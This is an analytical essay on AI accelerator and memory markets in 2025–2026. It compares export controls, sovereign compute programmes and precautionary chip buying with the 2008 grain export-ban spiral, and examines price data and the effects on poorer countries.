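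American export licences limit how many AI chips the Gulf states can import, so even wealthy buyers there cannot secure chips just by outbidding others, as the Philippines did with rice. The UAE's understanding with Washington allowed for up to 500,000 chips a year, though American companies operating there were to receive most of them. The first large authorisation for its national AI company, G42, came six months later and covered the equivalent of 35,000 chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for the same number.

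Chinese companies provide the best evidence of buying ahead of a restriction. In August 2023, with tighter American controls expected, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 accelerators for delivery that year. BIS barred exports of that accelerator model to China in October. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung, four months before BIS restricted it. Epoch AI's HBM figures for the end of 2024 are consistent with stockpiling.

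A similar surge came in early 2025, when Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the controls of the time. Fear of a ban had helped to increase demand. In April Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too, which left some of the chips made for these orders without a buyer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

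These purchases resemble those of frightened rice importers, even though Washington was not trying to protect American chip supplies. A buyer that expects to lose access gains by ordering early, whatever the seller's motive. Orders do not show how many chips sat unused, and ByteDance and Alibaba had large AI businesses that could use accelerators immediately. HBM is easier to store than to use because a company needs logic dies and packaging to turn it into accelerators.

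China's government has sometimes discouraged chip imports, the opposite of what a country worried about supply would do. In September 2025 it told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. Discouraging imports helped Huawei and other Chinese designers find customers. In the rice crisis of 2008, when shops were running out, no government would have turned away a willing seller to encourage its own farmers.

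### How the acts compare with a spiral

The table sorts the actions by the reason each government gave, the states affected and whether other governments copied them. It includes the reported Chinese instructions on the assumption that the reports are accurate.

| Act | Stated motive | Target | Did others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls, 2022–24 | Security | China and other named states | Japan and the Netherlands restricted equipment after American pressure |
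| Chinese controls on metals, 2023–24 | Security | All buyers at first, then a US ban | No broad imitation; this was itself retaliation |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Security | Caps on more than 120 countries | No; the US never enforced it |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Shortage and security | China and other countries of concern | Never law; a US rule adopted a similar condition |
| Dutch and Chinese acts over Nexperia, 2025 | Security of supply | One company and its customers | Retaliation only |
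| H200 rule, January 2026 | Security, with conditions about shortage | China and Macau | No known case |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Security | Users from China and other embargoed states; five transit countries | No known case in its first weeks |
| Reported steering of Chinese memory makers | Shortage | Foreign buyers generally | No known case |
| Sovereign compute programmes | Access, security and growth | No state | Yes; 67 countries by mid-2026 |
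| Chinese buying before controls | Fear of losing access | No state | Repeated by Chinese companies before successive controls |

Governments justified only a few of these acts by claiming a shortage at home, which is one of the signs of a spiral seen in grain. Of these, the GAIN AI Act never took effect, the H200 rule covers sales that Nvidia has stopped making, and the evidence for Chinese instructions to memory makers comes from press reports. Governments usually cite security instead, which makes the controls less likely to multiply each time prices rise, but also less likely to disappear when prices fall.

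Governments have also rarely copied one another's restrictions quickly. China took one day to answer the HBM controls and four to answer the Dutch seizure of control at Nexperia, as fast as any response in the rice crisis of March 2008. But China was punishing a particular government, whereas Egypt and Cambodia were trying to keep their own rice. Japan, the Netherlands and Malaysia adopted restrictions at American urging, and a country that gives in to such pressure may have plenty of chips. The five countries named in November 2026 have had less than three weeks to respond, so their restraint so far is weak evidence.

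Sovereign compute has spread as it would in a hoarding spiral, though over years instead of weeks. Governments may be reacting to each other's purchases or to American export controls. They may also all have concluded, after 2022, that AI had become useful enough to pay for. We can't distinguish these explanations from a list of programmes. We would need to test whether a government buys more after a neighbour does, accounting for growth in its own demand for AI.

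Buying beyond normal needs is the best-supported sign of hoarding, because Chinese orders rose shortly before known restrictions. Companies did most of that buying in response to a control aimed at China, so it shows that fear of exclusion can lead to hoarding, but not that governments everywhere have begun to hoard. Large announcements are a poor measure for the Gulf and the European Union, since neither can run chips that haven't been delivered, licensed or powered.

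The last mark, a sudden fall in prices once people see that stocks exist, would appear only when a panic ended. Such a fall would also be hard to trigger for accelerators, because governments announce how many chips they plan to buy but seldom how many uninstalled chips they have in storage. In 2008, by contrast, people knew roughly how much American rice Japan had in its warehouses.

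## Prices of accelerators and memory in 2025 and 2026

Hoarding by governments and companies would leave less hardware for everyone else, which should raise prices. Prices have risen steeply since late 2025, far more for memory than for accelerator rentals. Most of the increase comes from private demand for AI while factories cannot expand quickly. Companies' fear of running short has added to it, but government purchases are still too small to have had much effect.

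### Memory

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers each month or quarter. Traders and smaller buyers use the spot market, where prices change daily. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts how much contract prices will change each quarter, and the shortage soon led it to raise its forecasts. In October 2025, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected increase for that quarter from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. By February 2026, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) had raised the forecast increase for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent, a record.

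The table shows TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, and for NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +18–23% | – |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +8–13% |

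By the middle of 2026, DRAM cost about 4 times as much as at the end of 2025, and flash about 3.4 times as much. These estimates come from multiplying together the midpoints of the ranges in two reviews by DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, titled *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

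Prices of individual chips have moved similarly. A standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current type of DRAM in servers and PCs, cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Edaily (2026), a South Korean business newspaper, cites a measure from Japan's *Nikkei* that has more than doubled since the end of 2025 and set a record ten months in a row. CNAS reported that prices rose over 600 percent for some DRAM and over 300 percent for flash in 2025. Those figures are for the products that rose most. Average contract prices had their biggest increases later, in the first half of 2026.

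DRAM prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce expects quarterly increases to shrink from 5–10 percent in early 2027 to 0–5 percent in the second half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those rates, DRAM would still cost about a fifth more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

Some flash memory prices have already started to fall. Contract prices for a common type used in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months, Edaily reported on 1 December, because customers who found it too expensive or could not get enough had switched to other types. Spot prices fell about 20 percent in two weeks in November, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). TrendForce had forecast that flash contract prices would rise 15–20 percent in the last quarter of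 2026. It has since cut that forecast to the 8–13 percent in the table and expects all types of flash to become cheaper from the second quarter of 2027, Kwon Seo-ah (2026) reported for iNews24.

### Renting an accelerator

Few accelerators have a public sale price, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. Nvidia's H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour when it first became available, and for more than $8 as start-ups rushed to train models. The price then collapsed, as Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes. It has since partly recovered, though estimates of the recovery differ.

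| Chip | What the figure measures | Price per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | Mid-October 2026 |
| H100 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | Mid-October 2026 |
| B200 | Rental index | $2.31, then $4.95 | Early March, then late April 2026 |
| Chips from 2024 on | Median advertised price | $2.12, then $5.45 | October 2024, then November 2026 |
| Chips from 2020–23 | Median advertised price | $1.35, then $1.60 | October 2024, then November 2026 |
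| Older chips | Median advertised price | $1.77, then $1.06 | October 2024, then November 2026 |

Both H100 figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap between them suggests that many customers pay less than the advertised price. CNAS wrote in May that the H100 rented for more than it had several years earlier. That is true if the comparison is with the slump, but during the first rush an H100 cost about three times as much to rent as it does now. Any recovery is unusual, because an accelerator normally loses value as faster ones arrive.

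The B200 figures, which the investor Tunguz (2026) took from the Ornn index, are the best evidence of a sudden squeeze because they follow a single model over eight weeks. The comparison between age groups in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* exaggerates the rise for new chips. The newest group includes the B300 and the RTX 5090, neither of which was on sale in October 2024, so the later median covers a different set of chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a far higher "implied" price of $9.52 for the B200 in late November, which is hard to reconcile with the other measures.

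Prices can also understate a shortage when there is nothing left to rent, because price indexes don't capture customers who give up looking. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys both cloud companies and their customers, described capacity as almost impossible to find in early 2026.

The rise in rents in spring 2026 is better evidence of real demand than a long list of orders for chips, because a company can stockpile chips but can't store an hour of computing. Some customers may reserve machines and leave them idle, but most people who pay by the hour want the computing now.

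### Full factories and long order books

TSMC was using about 70 percent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS. By the end of the year it was delaying maintenance to produce more chips on the same machines. In November 2025 its chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs chips with Google. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and all of a fourth Arizona plant that the company has not started to build.

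Memory makers have similar backlogs. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that contracts signed or under negotiation would take essentially all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, Kwon reported. Binding contracts cover only somewhat more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028.

Sources disagree about whether the supply of memory is shrinking or growing. The trade newspaper Digitimes reported in October that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026 as makers add capacity, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Both could be right if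 Han's sources mean the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts. A fall of that size in total output would be hard to reconcile with DRAM sales of $192.6 billion in the third quarter and makers eager to sell at record prices.

### Why memory became scarce

Demand from AI companies is the best-supported cause. CNAS reported in May that the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that spending by the major cloud companies would grow by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. It also forecast that memory would make up 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

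Those shares imply that much of the extra money will go to higher prices instead of more machines. Indexed to 100 in 2025, the companies' capital spending would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would account for 93 of that in 2026 and 202 in 2027, so spending on everything else, including logic chips for accelerators, buildings and power, would fall from 105 to 95. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 memory sales, which makes the shift less extreme, but it still expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69 percent. Memory makers, most of them South Korean, are thus making the kind of gain that grain exporters made by taxing exports, though the South Korean government has not had to restrict anything.

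Supply did not respond because memory makers invested little in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. CNAS adds that they can no longer count on technical progress to fit much more memory onto each wafer. But weak investment alone would not have caused a shortage.

The switch to HBM made conventional DRAM scarcer. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group that favours open markets in digital technology, reports that HBM used 2 percent of memory makers' wafers in 2023 and would use about 20 percent by the end of 2026. If the total had stayed the same, conventional DRAM would have lost nearly a fifth of its wafers. But that change took three years, and most of the price rise came in six months.

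Prices have recently risen faster for other DRAM than for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026 even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, TechRadar reported, citing the research firm Counterpoint. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running ordinary software, need both accelerators and general-purpose servers, which use standard DRAM. AI companies therefore now compete with PC makers for the same memory chips.

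The Internet Governance Project blames American policy for part of the shortage of ordinary DRAM in Western markets. The Pentagon listed CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, as a Chinese military company in January 2025. American companies may still buy from CXMT, but most avoid it in case the Commerce Department imposes stricter limits. The group argues that the shortage would end almost immediately if Apple could safely sign a large contract with CXMT.

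That claim is much too strong. According to TrendForce, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, and three Taiwanese companies earned about 3 percent. That leaves at most 10 percent for CXMT and every other maker. CXMT's share of output may be larger than its share of revenue if it sells cheaply, but it already has customers and has reportedly turned foreign ones away. A contract with Apple would mostly take memory from Chinese buyers, who would then have to find it elsewhere.

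American limits on chipmaking equipment are more likely to have worsened the shortage, because they restrict how much CXMT can produce. They predate the price surge, so they don't explain its timing. They can explain why less new supply came from China once prices rose, but nobody has measured how much more CXMT would have built without them.

Seventeen repair shops and consumers have filed a class action in the United States accusing the three leading memory makers of conspiring to limit the supply of conventional DRAM. TrendForce describes "disciplined production cuts" in older types of DRAM and says flash makers held back drives for PCs in spring 2026 to keep prices up. But each company could have limited supply without consulting the others, because server memory is more profitable. Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, in December 2025 for much the same reason.

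### Double ordering, then and now

The double ordering of 2020–22 began after carmakers and electronics companies, expecting a slump early in the pandemic, cancelled orders for chips. When sales recovered, chipmakers had already given their capacity to other customers. Carmakers could not finish cars because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Customers then placed duplicate orders because they feared running short.

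Suppose customers need 100 chips in total, but a factory can make only 80 and divides them in proportion to orders. If customers order what they need, each receives 80 percent of its order. A single customer can get all the chips it needs by ordering a quarter more. But if every customer does this, orders rise to 125, the factory fills 64 percent of each order, and each customer still receives 80 percent of what it needs. If they all raise their orders again to allow for the lower rate, the total reaches about 156.

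The manufacturer sees only the orders, so it concludes that demand is nearly twice what it can supply and builds new lines. When those lines open, customers cancel their duplicate orders and use up the stock they have accumulated. Orders then fall below the 100 chips that customers need, leaving the manufacturer with production capacity it cannot use. This is a collective-action problem among companies, and it can grow even when prices hardly move, because a cancellable order costs the customer almost nothing.

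Several signs now point to precautionary buying. In February TrendForce reported that buyers were actively stockpiling solid-state drives for servers. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC makers built up inventories aggressively in the first half of 2026 and were still buying heavily by autumn because they expected tight supply in 2027. They did so even though high memory prices were already hurting laptop sales. Some server customers also accumulated drives unintentionally, because they couldn't get enough processors to finish the machines.

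Fear of shortages also helped push up memory prices. DRAMeXchange (2026) reported that cloud companies accepted large increases in the second quarter and that other customers followed to secure their share. But it also found that memory makers' inventories were extremely low, so the makers were not holding back finished chips.

The clearest sign of hoarding is in flash memory. Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders in the last quarter of 2026 because they had too few accelerators, large stocks of drives and less income from AI than they had expected. Kwon reported that these cuts were larger than the extra orders from North America. Seo Young-wook (2026), of the South Korean news site Newspim, reported that spot sellers lowered their prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further falls. Weak sales of phones and PCs also explain part of the fall in prices. Flash makers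 plan to raise output by 25 to 30 percent in 2027, and the last shortage ended when buyers lived off their stocks just as new supply arrived.

DRAM has followed a different course. Some Chinese companies also cut their orders for server DRAM, but North American companies quickly took the supply they gave up. That suggests real unmet demand, unless the North American companies are building stocks of their own. They had already placed additional orders after signing long-term agreements, which could mean that their needs had grown or that they feared running short.

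The last episode has made manufacturers cautious. TrendForce says memory makers now try to judge how much each customer will actually use before allocating supply. TSMC's chief executive has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and the company reserves capacity for customers with steady records, such as Apple, even at lower prices. This caution reduces the risk of a glut but prolongs the present shortage. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Howell (2026) still sees a risk of overcapacity once the new plants open.

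### How much governments buy

CNAS compares the $30 million that Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists access to computing power, with the roughly $690 billion that large cloud companies planned to spend that year. That is about $23,000 of private money for every public dollar. The comparison exaggerates the difference between public and private spending, since this is a small programme for researchers and other governments have much larger plans.

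The European Union's €20 billion gigafactory fund, a fairer example, equals only about 3 percent of what the five American companies planned to spend in 2026, and the EU will spread it over several years. Public programmes are also small when measured in chips. Europe's gigafactories, India's subsidised pool, South Korea's public programmes and the two Gulf authorisations of November 2025 add up to about 660,000 accelerators. Analysts expected Google alone to have about 3 million made in 2026, even after cutting their forecast by a million because of a packaging shortage. The comparison is rough because chips differ in power, but nobody has yet ordered most of the accelerators in the public total.

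In its reviews of the memory market in 2026, TrendForce attributes demand to cloud companies, server makers, and PC and phone brands, and does not mention governments as buyers. Governments may still have prompted some of these purchases. India's subsidies lead private companies to want more accelerators, and Chinese companies bought HBM early because they feared American controls. Even modest extra purchases raise prices somewhat when supply is fixed.

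Prices alone are not enough to separate the effect of state action from that of private demand. An accelerator bought by a ministry uses the same wafers and memory as one bought by Amazon, so it has the same effect on the price. Isolating the effect of governments would require knowing how many chips each state bought, when, and whether a company would have bought them otherwise. Announcements of future data centres provide none of this information.

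### Price gaps between markets

Grain economists got around this problem by using the gap between domestic and world prices. For chips, the nearest equivalent is the discount on memory from CXMT. The Internet Governance Project cites reports that CXMT's parts sell in some channels at prices far below those in Western markets. If Chinese officials are steering CXMT toward domestic buyers, as press reports suggest, prices should be lower in China. But the discount could also compensate customers for the risk of buying from a company that Washington might blacklist. And Chinese customers do not seem well protected, since Edaily reports that some are postponing DRAM purchases because prices are too high.

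American export controls should create a price gap for accelerators too, making them more expensive in China than elsewhere. The rental figures above do not separate Chinese customers from others, so they cannot show the size of the gap. The controls should also make accelerators slightly cheaper outside China, because they leave more for buyers there. A high price in China would therefore not mean that the controls had raised prices elsewhere.

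The controls may have lowered the price of flash worldwide. Accelerators need storage and memory to be useful, so a Chinese cloud company that cannot get accelerators also needs fewer drives. This rarely happens with grain, since a country that cannot buy wheat usually wants more rice. The controls are only one reason for China's shortage of accelerators, because Beijing has also discouraged some imports.

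The widest gap in the available figures is between customers with long-term contracts and those without. Price ceilings in these contracts now cover nearly half the DRAM that customers buy, according to Evertiq. In late November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60 on the spot market, a quarter more than the September contract price, and an older 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $43, over 50 percent more than its October contract price. The contracts partly protect buyers from price increases, though private companies negotiated them without government involvement. Buyers with a ceiling can keep using as much memory as before, so those without one have to cut back further. Shipments of phones and PCs have fallen by about 20 percent.

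## Effects on poorer states

When a good runs short, the poorest buyers usually cut back the most. Economists have studied this for food by estimating how many households a price rise pushes below the poverty line. There is much less evidence for chips, and a chip shortage usually causes delays rather than hunger.

### Poverty and the price of food

Ivanic and Martin (2008), in *Implications of Higher Global Food Prices for Poverty in Low-Income Countries*, used survey records of about 92,000 households in nine countries. For each family, they subtracted what it spent on staple foods from what it earned by selling them, then multiplied the result by the percentage change in price. A family that buys $700 of staples a year and sells $200 worth loses $250 if prices rise by half, while one that grows exactly what it eats loses nothing. They then counted the families that crossed the poverty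 line of about a dollar a day.

Between 2005 and 2007, world prices rose by about 80 percent for maize, 70 percent for wheat and 25 percent for rice. Higher food prices raised the poverty rate by an estimated average of 3.0 percentage points, or 2.7 points after accounting for higher unskilled wages. Poverty rose more in cities than in the countryside, where more families sell food. It rose by 7.8 points in Nicaragua but fell by 2.0 points in Vietnam, where few of the rural poor are landless and many sell rice.

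Food prices kept rising into 2008. Ivanic and Martin guessed that two-thirds of the increase reached domestic markets, which gave an average rise in poverty of 4.5 percentage points. Across the 2.3 billion people in low-income countries, that meant 105 million more poor people. They urged great caution about the figure because they had extrapolated it from nine countries. In *Estimating the Short-Run Poverty Impacts of the 2010–11 Surge in Food Prices*, Ivanic, Martin and Zaman made a similar calculation for 28 countries in the second half of 2010 and again found that poverty increased.

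These estimates cover higher food prices from all causes. Anderson, Ivanic and Martin (2014), in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation, and Poverty*, isolated the effect of changes in trade barriers. They estimated that this price insulation left about 8 million more people in poverty in 2008, though the figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The net effect was small because higher prices in some countries offset the protection in others.

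Higher food prices can also reduce poverty if they last, because farmers grow more and hire more workers, which raises wages. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Food Price Changes on Poverty* (Ivanic and Martin, 2015) added these responses to a model of households in 31 developing countries and used the results to estimate the global effect.

| Rise in all food prices | Change in world poverty rate, short run | Change in world poverty rate, long run |
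|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| 50% | +5.8 points | −5.8 points |
| 100% | +13 points | −8.7 points |

In the short-run column, families can change what they eat, but harvests and wages stay fixed. Most of the difference between the columns comes from wages, which matter to the many poor people who work on other people's land or in towns. The world average does not hold everywhere. When food prices double, poverty falls in the long run in only 16 of the 31 countries, and it rises in cities.

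Headey's *Food Prices and Poverty Reduction in the Long Run* also used national statistics to compare changes in food prices and poverty across countries. It found that higher prices reduced poverty over one to five years, though the size of the effect was uncertain. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, calls the evidence inconclusive because simulations find that higher food prices increase poverty, while surveys find that they reduce it, at least in rural areas.

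The short-run estimates fit export bans better, because a price spike like the one in 2008 can end before farmers sell the extra crops they planted. The long-run model also assumes that the price rise comes from abroad and that the country's own harvest is normal. Importers often face a ban and a bad harvest together, and then their farmers have little to sell at the higher price.

### When the neighbours stopped selling

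Afghanistan was in that position in 2008. Drought gave it its worst wheat harvest since 2000. Pakistan, its biggest supplier, banned exports, as did Iran and Kazakhstan. The Afghan government abolished its import tariffs on wheat and flour that February, but this did little to lower prices while those countries kept their grain. Flour prices more than doubled between autumn 2007 and summer 2008.

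*Rising Food Prices and Declining Food Security* (D'Souza, 2011) describes the effect on families, using a survey of more than 20,000 households spread over that year. For every 1 percent rise in the price of flour, a household's food consumption fell by 0.20 percent in real value, 0.25 percent in protein and 0.07 percent in calories. If those rates held as the price doubled, households lost between 13 and 20 percent of their food by value but only 5 to 7 percent of their calories, because they gave up better food to keep up their calories. Families in cities even bought more wheat as its price rose, because it was still the cheapest way to fill up and they could no longer afford much else.

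The bans were only one cause of this, along with the drought and high world prices. About 28 percent of Afghans were getting fewer than 2,100 calories a day, and D'Souza warns that even a short period of poor nutrition can have lasting effects on young children.

India's rice export ban in October 2007 cut Bangladesh off from a supplier it had depended on for years. Private traders had been importing subsidised rice from India's public stocks since 2002/03, which kept Bangladeshi prices unusually stable. Dorosh and Rashid (2012), in *Bangladesh Rice Trade and Price Stabilization*, estimate that these imports saved consumers between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion in total and cost Bangladeshi farmers about as much. In the six months after the ban, wholesale prices were 45 percent higher in real terms than a year earlier.

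After a cyclone struck Bangladesh in November 2007, the Indian foreign minister offered it 500,000 tonnes of rice. *Troublesome import of Indian rice* (Zahid, 2008) reported in March 2008 that the first 2,000 tonnes had only just arrived. Bangladesh had agreed to pay $399 a tonne for the first 100,000 tonnes, but the sellers now wanted $550 for the rest, more than its government could afford. Hundreds of loaded trucks were also stuck at the border because India had raised its minimum export price from $505 to $650. *India suddenly imposes ban on non-Basmati rice export*, in The Financial Express, reported that Indian customs officers stopped private shipments for which importers had already opened letters of credit.

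Richer importers had more choice. Slayton records that the Philippines paid as much as $1,220 a tonne that April, more than twice the price that had been too high for Bangladesh.

Most of the rice eventually reached Bangladesh, which imported 1.7 million tonnes in 2007/08, but the delay caused much of the harm. Dorosh and Rashid calculate that another 300,000 tonnes would have kept prices stable from November to April. That is about 1 percent of a year's harvest, and less than India had promised.

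When India banned rice exports in 2007, Bangladeshis had reason to fear another famine. In 1974 their country had been short of both rice and the foreign currency to buy it, and a famine killed about 1.5 million people. After the ban, Bangladeshi policymakers no longer saw India as a reliable supplier, so many people called for much larger public stocks.

### Where the accelerators are

Most countries have no large supply of accelerators to lose. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. These providers had 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres), and 132 of them had accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training AI models.

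*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses "Compute North" for countries with enough infrastructure to develop AI, "Compute South" for those equipped mainly to run finished models, and "Compute Desert" for those with no meaningful capacity. On the count of nine providers, about 160 countries would be in the Compute Desert. This somewhat overstates the lack of capacity, because the count leaves out smaller cloud companies, university clusters and government supercomputers. It also counts places rather than chips, so it doesn't distinguish a country with a few hundred accelerators from one with many thousands.

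A country may not have sole authority over the data centres on its soil, because foreign governments can claim authority over their own companies that operate there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public reports up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of these projects by number and 48 percent by investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, their share by value was 56 percent.

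Chinese companies had a smaller share, 5 percent of total value, and were most prominent in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal and in parts of South Asia, including Bangladesh. Host-country companies operated only 11 percent by value, but the true figure could be much higher because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. India and South Africa both had large projects with no known American or Chinese operator.

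Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data well before the 2026 shortage and before most sovereign AI projects began, so hoarding can't have caused the inequality they found. It could make that inequality harder to reduce, since a country starting with no compute has to buy at current prices and wait in the queue.

### Dearer phones and computing time

In poorer countries, the memory shortage affects far more people than the accelerator shortage does, because people there buy phones, which contain memory. Memory rose from 20 percent of the component cost of a typical low-end smartphone in the third quarter of 2025 to 54 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research estimates reported in *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026, *Korea Herald*).

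The two shares are enough to estimate roughly how much more the phone cost to make. Suppose the parts first cost $50, including $10 for memory. If the other $40 of parts stayed the same price and now make up 46 percent of the total, the total is $87. Memory has risen from $10 to $47, and the total cost of parts has risen by about 74 percent.

Makers of cheap phones can raise prices, install less memory or use second-hand memory chips. TrendForce expects 7 to 9 percent of smartphones shipped in 2027 to contain memory taken from old devices, up from 3 to 4 percent in 2026. Most of these chips go into basic 4G phones that sell for under $190. A recovered chip can work as well as a new one. But an engineer told Moon that the heat used to remove it can cause tiny cracks, and that suppliers may know little about how its first owner used it.

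The drop in world shipments of phones and PCs doesn't show how many people in Africa, South Asia or Latin America went without a device, or how many kept an old phone for another year. Hoarding by governments caused little of this harm, since most of the memory shortage came from private demand.

Ivanic and Martin's household method allows a rough comparison with food. The poorest families spend about three-quarters of their income on staples. If staple prices rise by 40 percent, such a family that sells no staples loses purchasing power worth 30 percent of its income. If phone prices rise by 40 percent, a family that earns $1,800 a year and buys a $100 phone every three years loses about 0.7 percent. That excludes what the family might have earned with a working phone, but even a loss several times larger would be far smaller than the loss from higher food prices.

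Renting an accelerator costs about the same in dollars wherever the customer lives, so it is much harder to afford on a low income. In October 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, or $2,740 for 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks of continuous use. The table compares that total with gross domestic product (GDP) per person, using approximate World Bank figures.

| Country | GDP per person, 2024 | 1,000 hours on one H100, as a share of GDP per person |
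|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $2,200 | 125% |
| Bangladesh | $2,600 | 105% |
| Brazil | $10,300 | 27% |
| United States | $86,000 | 3% |

Rents for the newer B200 chip jumped in spring 2026, adding $2,640 to the price of 1,000 hours. For a university group in Nairobi, that increase alone was more than the average Kenyan produces in a year. The table measures how heavy the cost is, not how many people gave up renting chips. A Kenyan software company that earns euros from European customers may manage well, while a public university paid in shillings has a much harder time.

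### Waiting for a licence

Export licensing can stop a middle-income country from buying hardware it can afford. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* reports that American officials argued for years in the 1980s over whether to let India buy a supercomputer, because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. They eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray. Two years later, the next administration faced the same question about Brazil and Israel. India meanwhile began building its own supercomputers, much as Bangladesh had turned to growing its own rice after 1974, and completed the first, PARAM 8000, in 1991.

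Brazil is affected again because the American rule of November 2026 requires local companies to apply for licences. The rule is too new for anyone to know how long licences will take or how many the US government will refuse.

The cost of a delay depends mainly on whether the buyer can rent chips in the meantime. Suppose a Brazilian company orders 1,000 accelerators and waits six months for its licence. Renting 1,000 H100s for those six months at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $12 million. The company would not yet have paid for its own chips or the power to run them, so it would lose the difference between the cost of renting and the cost of owning. If it cannot rent, perhaps because its customers' data must stay in Brazil, it loses six months of business.

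Most countries can still rent compute abroad, since the new rule limits remote access only for companies from China and a few other places. The leading AI companies also sell access to their models almost everywhere. The Cairo Review essay lists Iran, Syria and North Korea as exceptions, but adds that a supplier can withdraw access at any time and that companies often restrict it more than export rules require. Bangladesh similarly had cheap, plentiful Indian rice for years until an official decision in another country stopped the supply.

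The essay also argues that such restrictions can be unjust to countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China. It draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade should offer fair gains to everyone involved. Rules that favour some traders at the expense of others fail that test. It also draws on Laura Valentini, who treats severe economic restrictions as coercion that powerful states must be able to justify to the people affected. Both arguments are stronger when a country has no other way to get computing power. If its companies can rent computing power that they can't import, the injustice is real but limited. The essay also accepts that compute is most useful to countries with institutions able to use it well.

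Models with downloadable weights reduce the risk of a cut-off, because nobody can take back a file a user has already copied. They are also nearly as capable as the best models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the leading closed models. A university in Dhaka could run such a model on rented machines and switch providers if one refused to serve it. It would still need access to machines, and developers could stop releasing the weights of their newer models.

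### When cheaper AI makes up for dearer chips

The strongest reason to doubt that poorer countries are losing out is the falling cost of using AI. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell far faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

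Suppose a service in Kenya answers farmers' questions by text message and pays $1,000 a month for computing, all of it rent for accelerators. The service always switches to the cheapest model that answers well enough. Rents then rise over eight weeks as they did for the B200 and stay at the higher level, while the computing needed for each answer falls steadily by a factor of 13 a year.

| Time since rents began to rise | Rent per hour | Computing needed per answer | Monthly bill |
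|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $2.31 | 100% | $1,000 |
| 8 weeks | $4.95 | 67% | $1,450 |
| 16 weeks | $4.95 | 46% | $980 |
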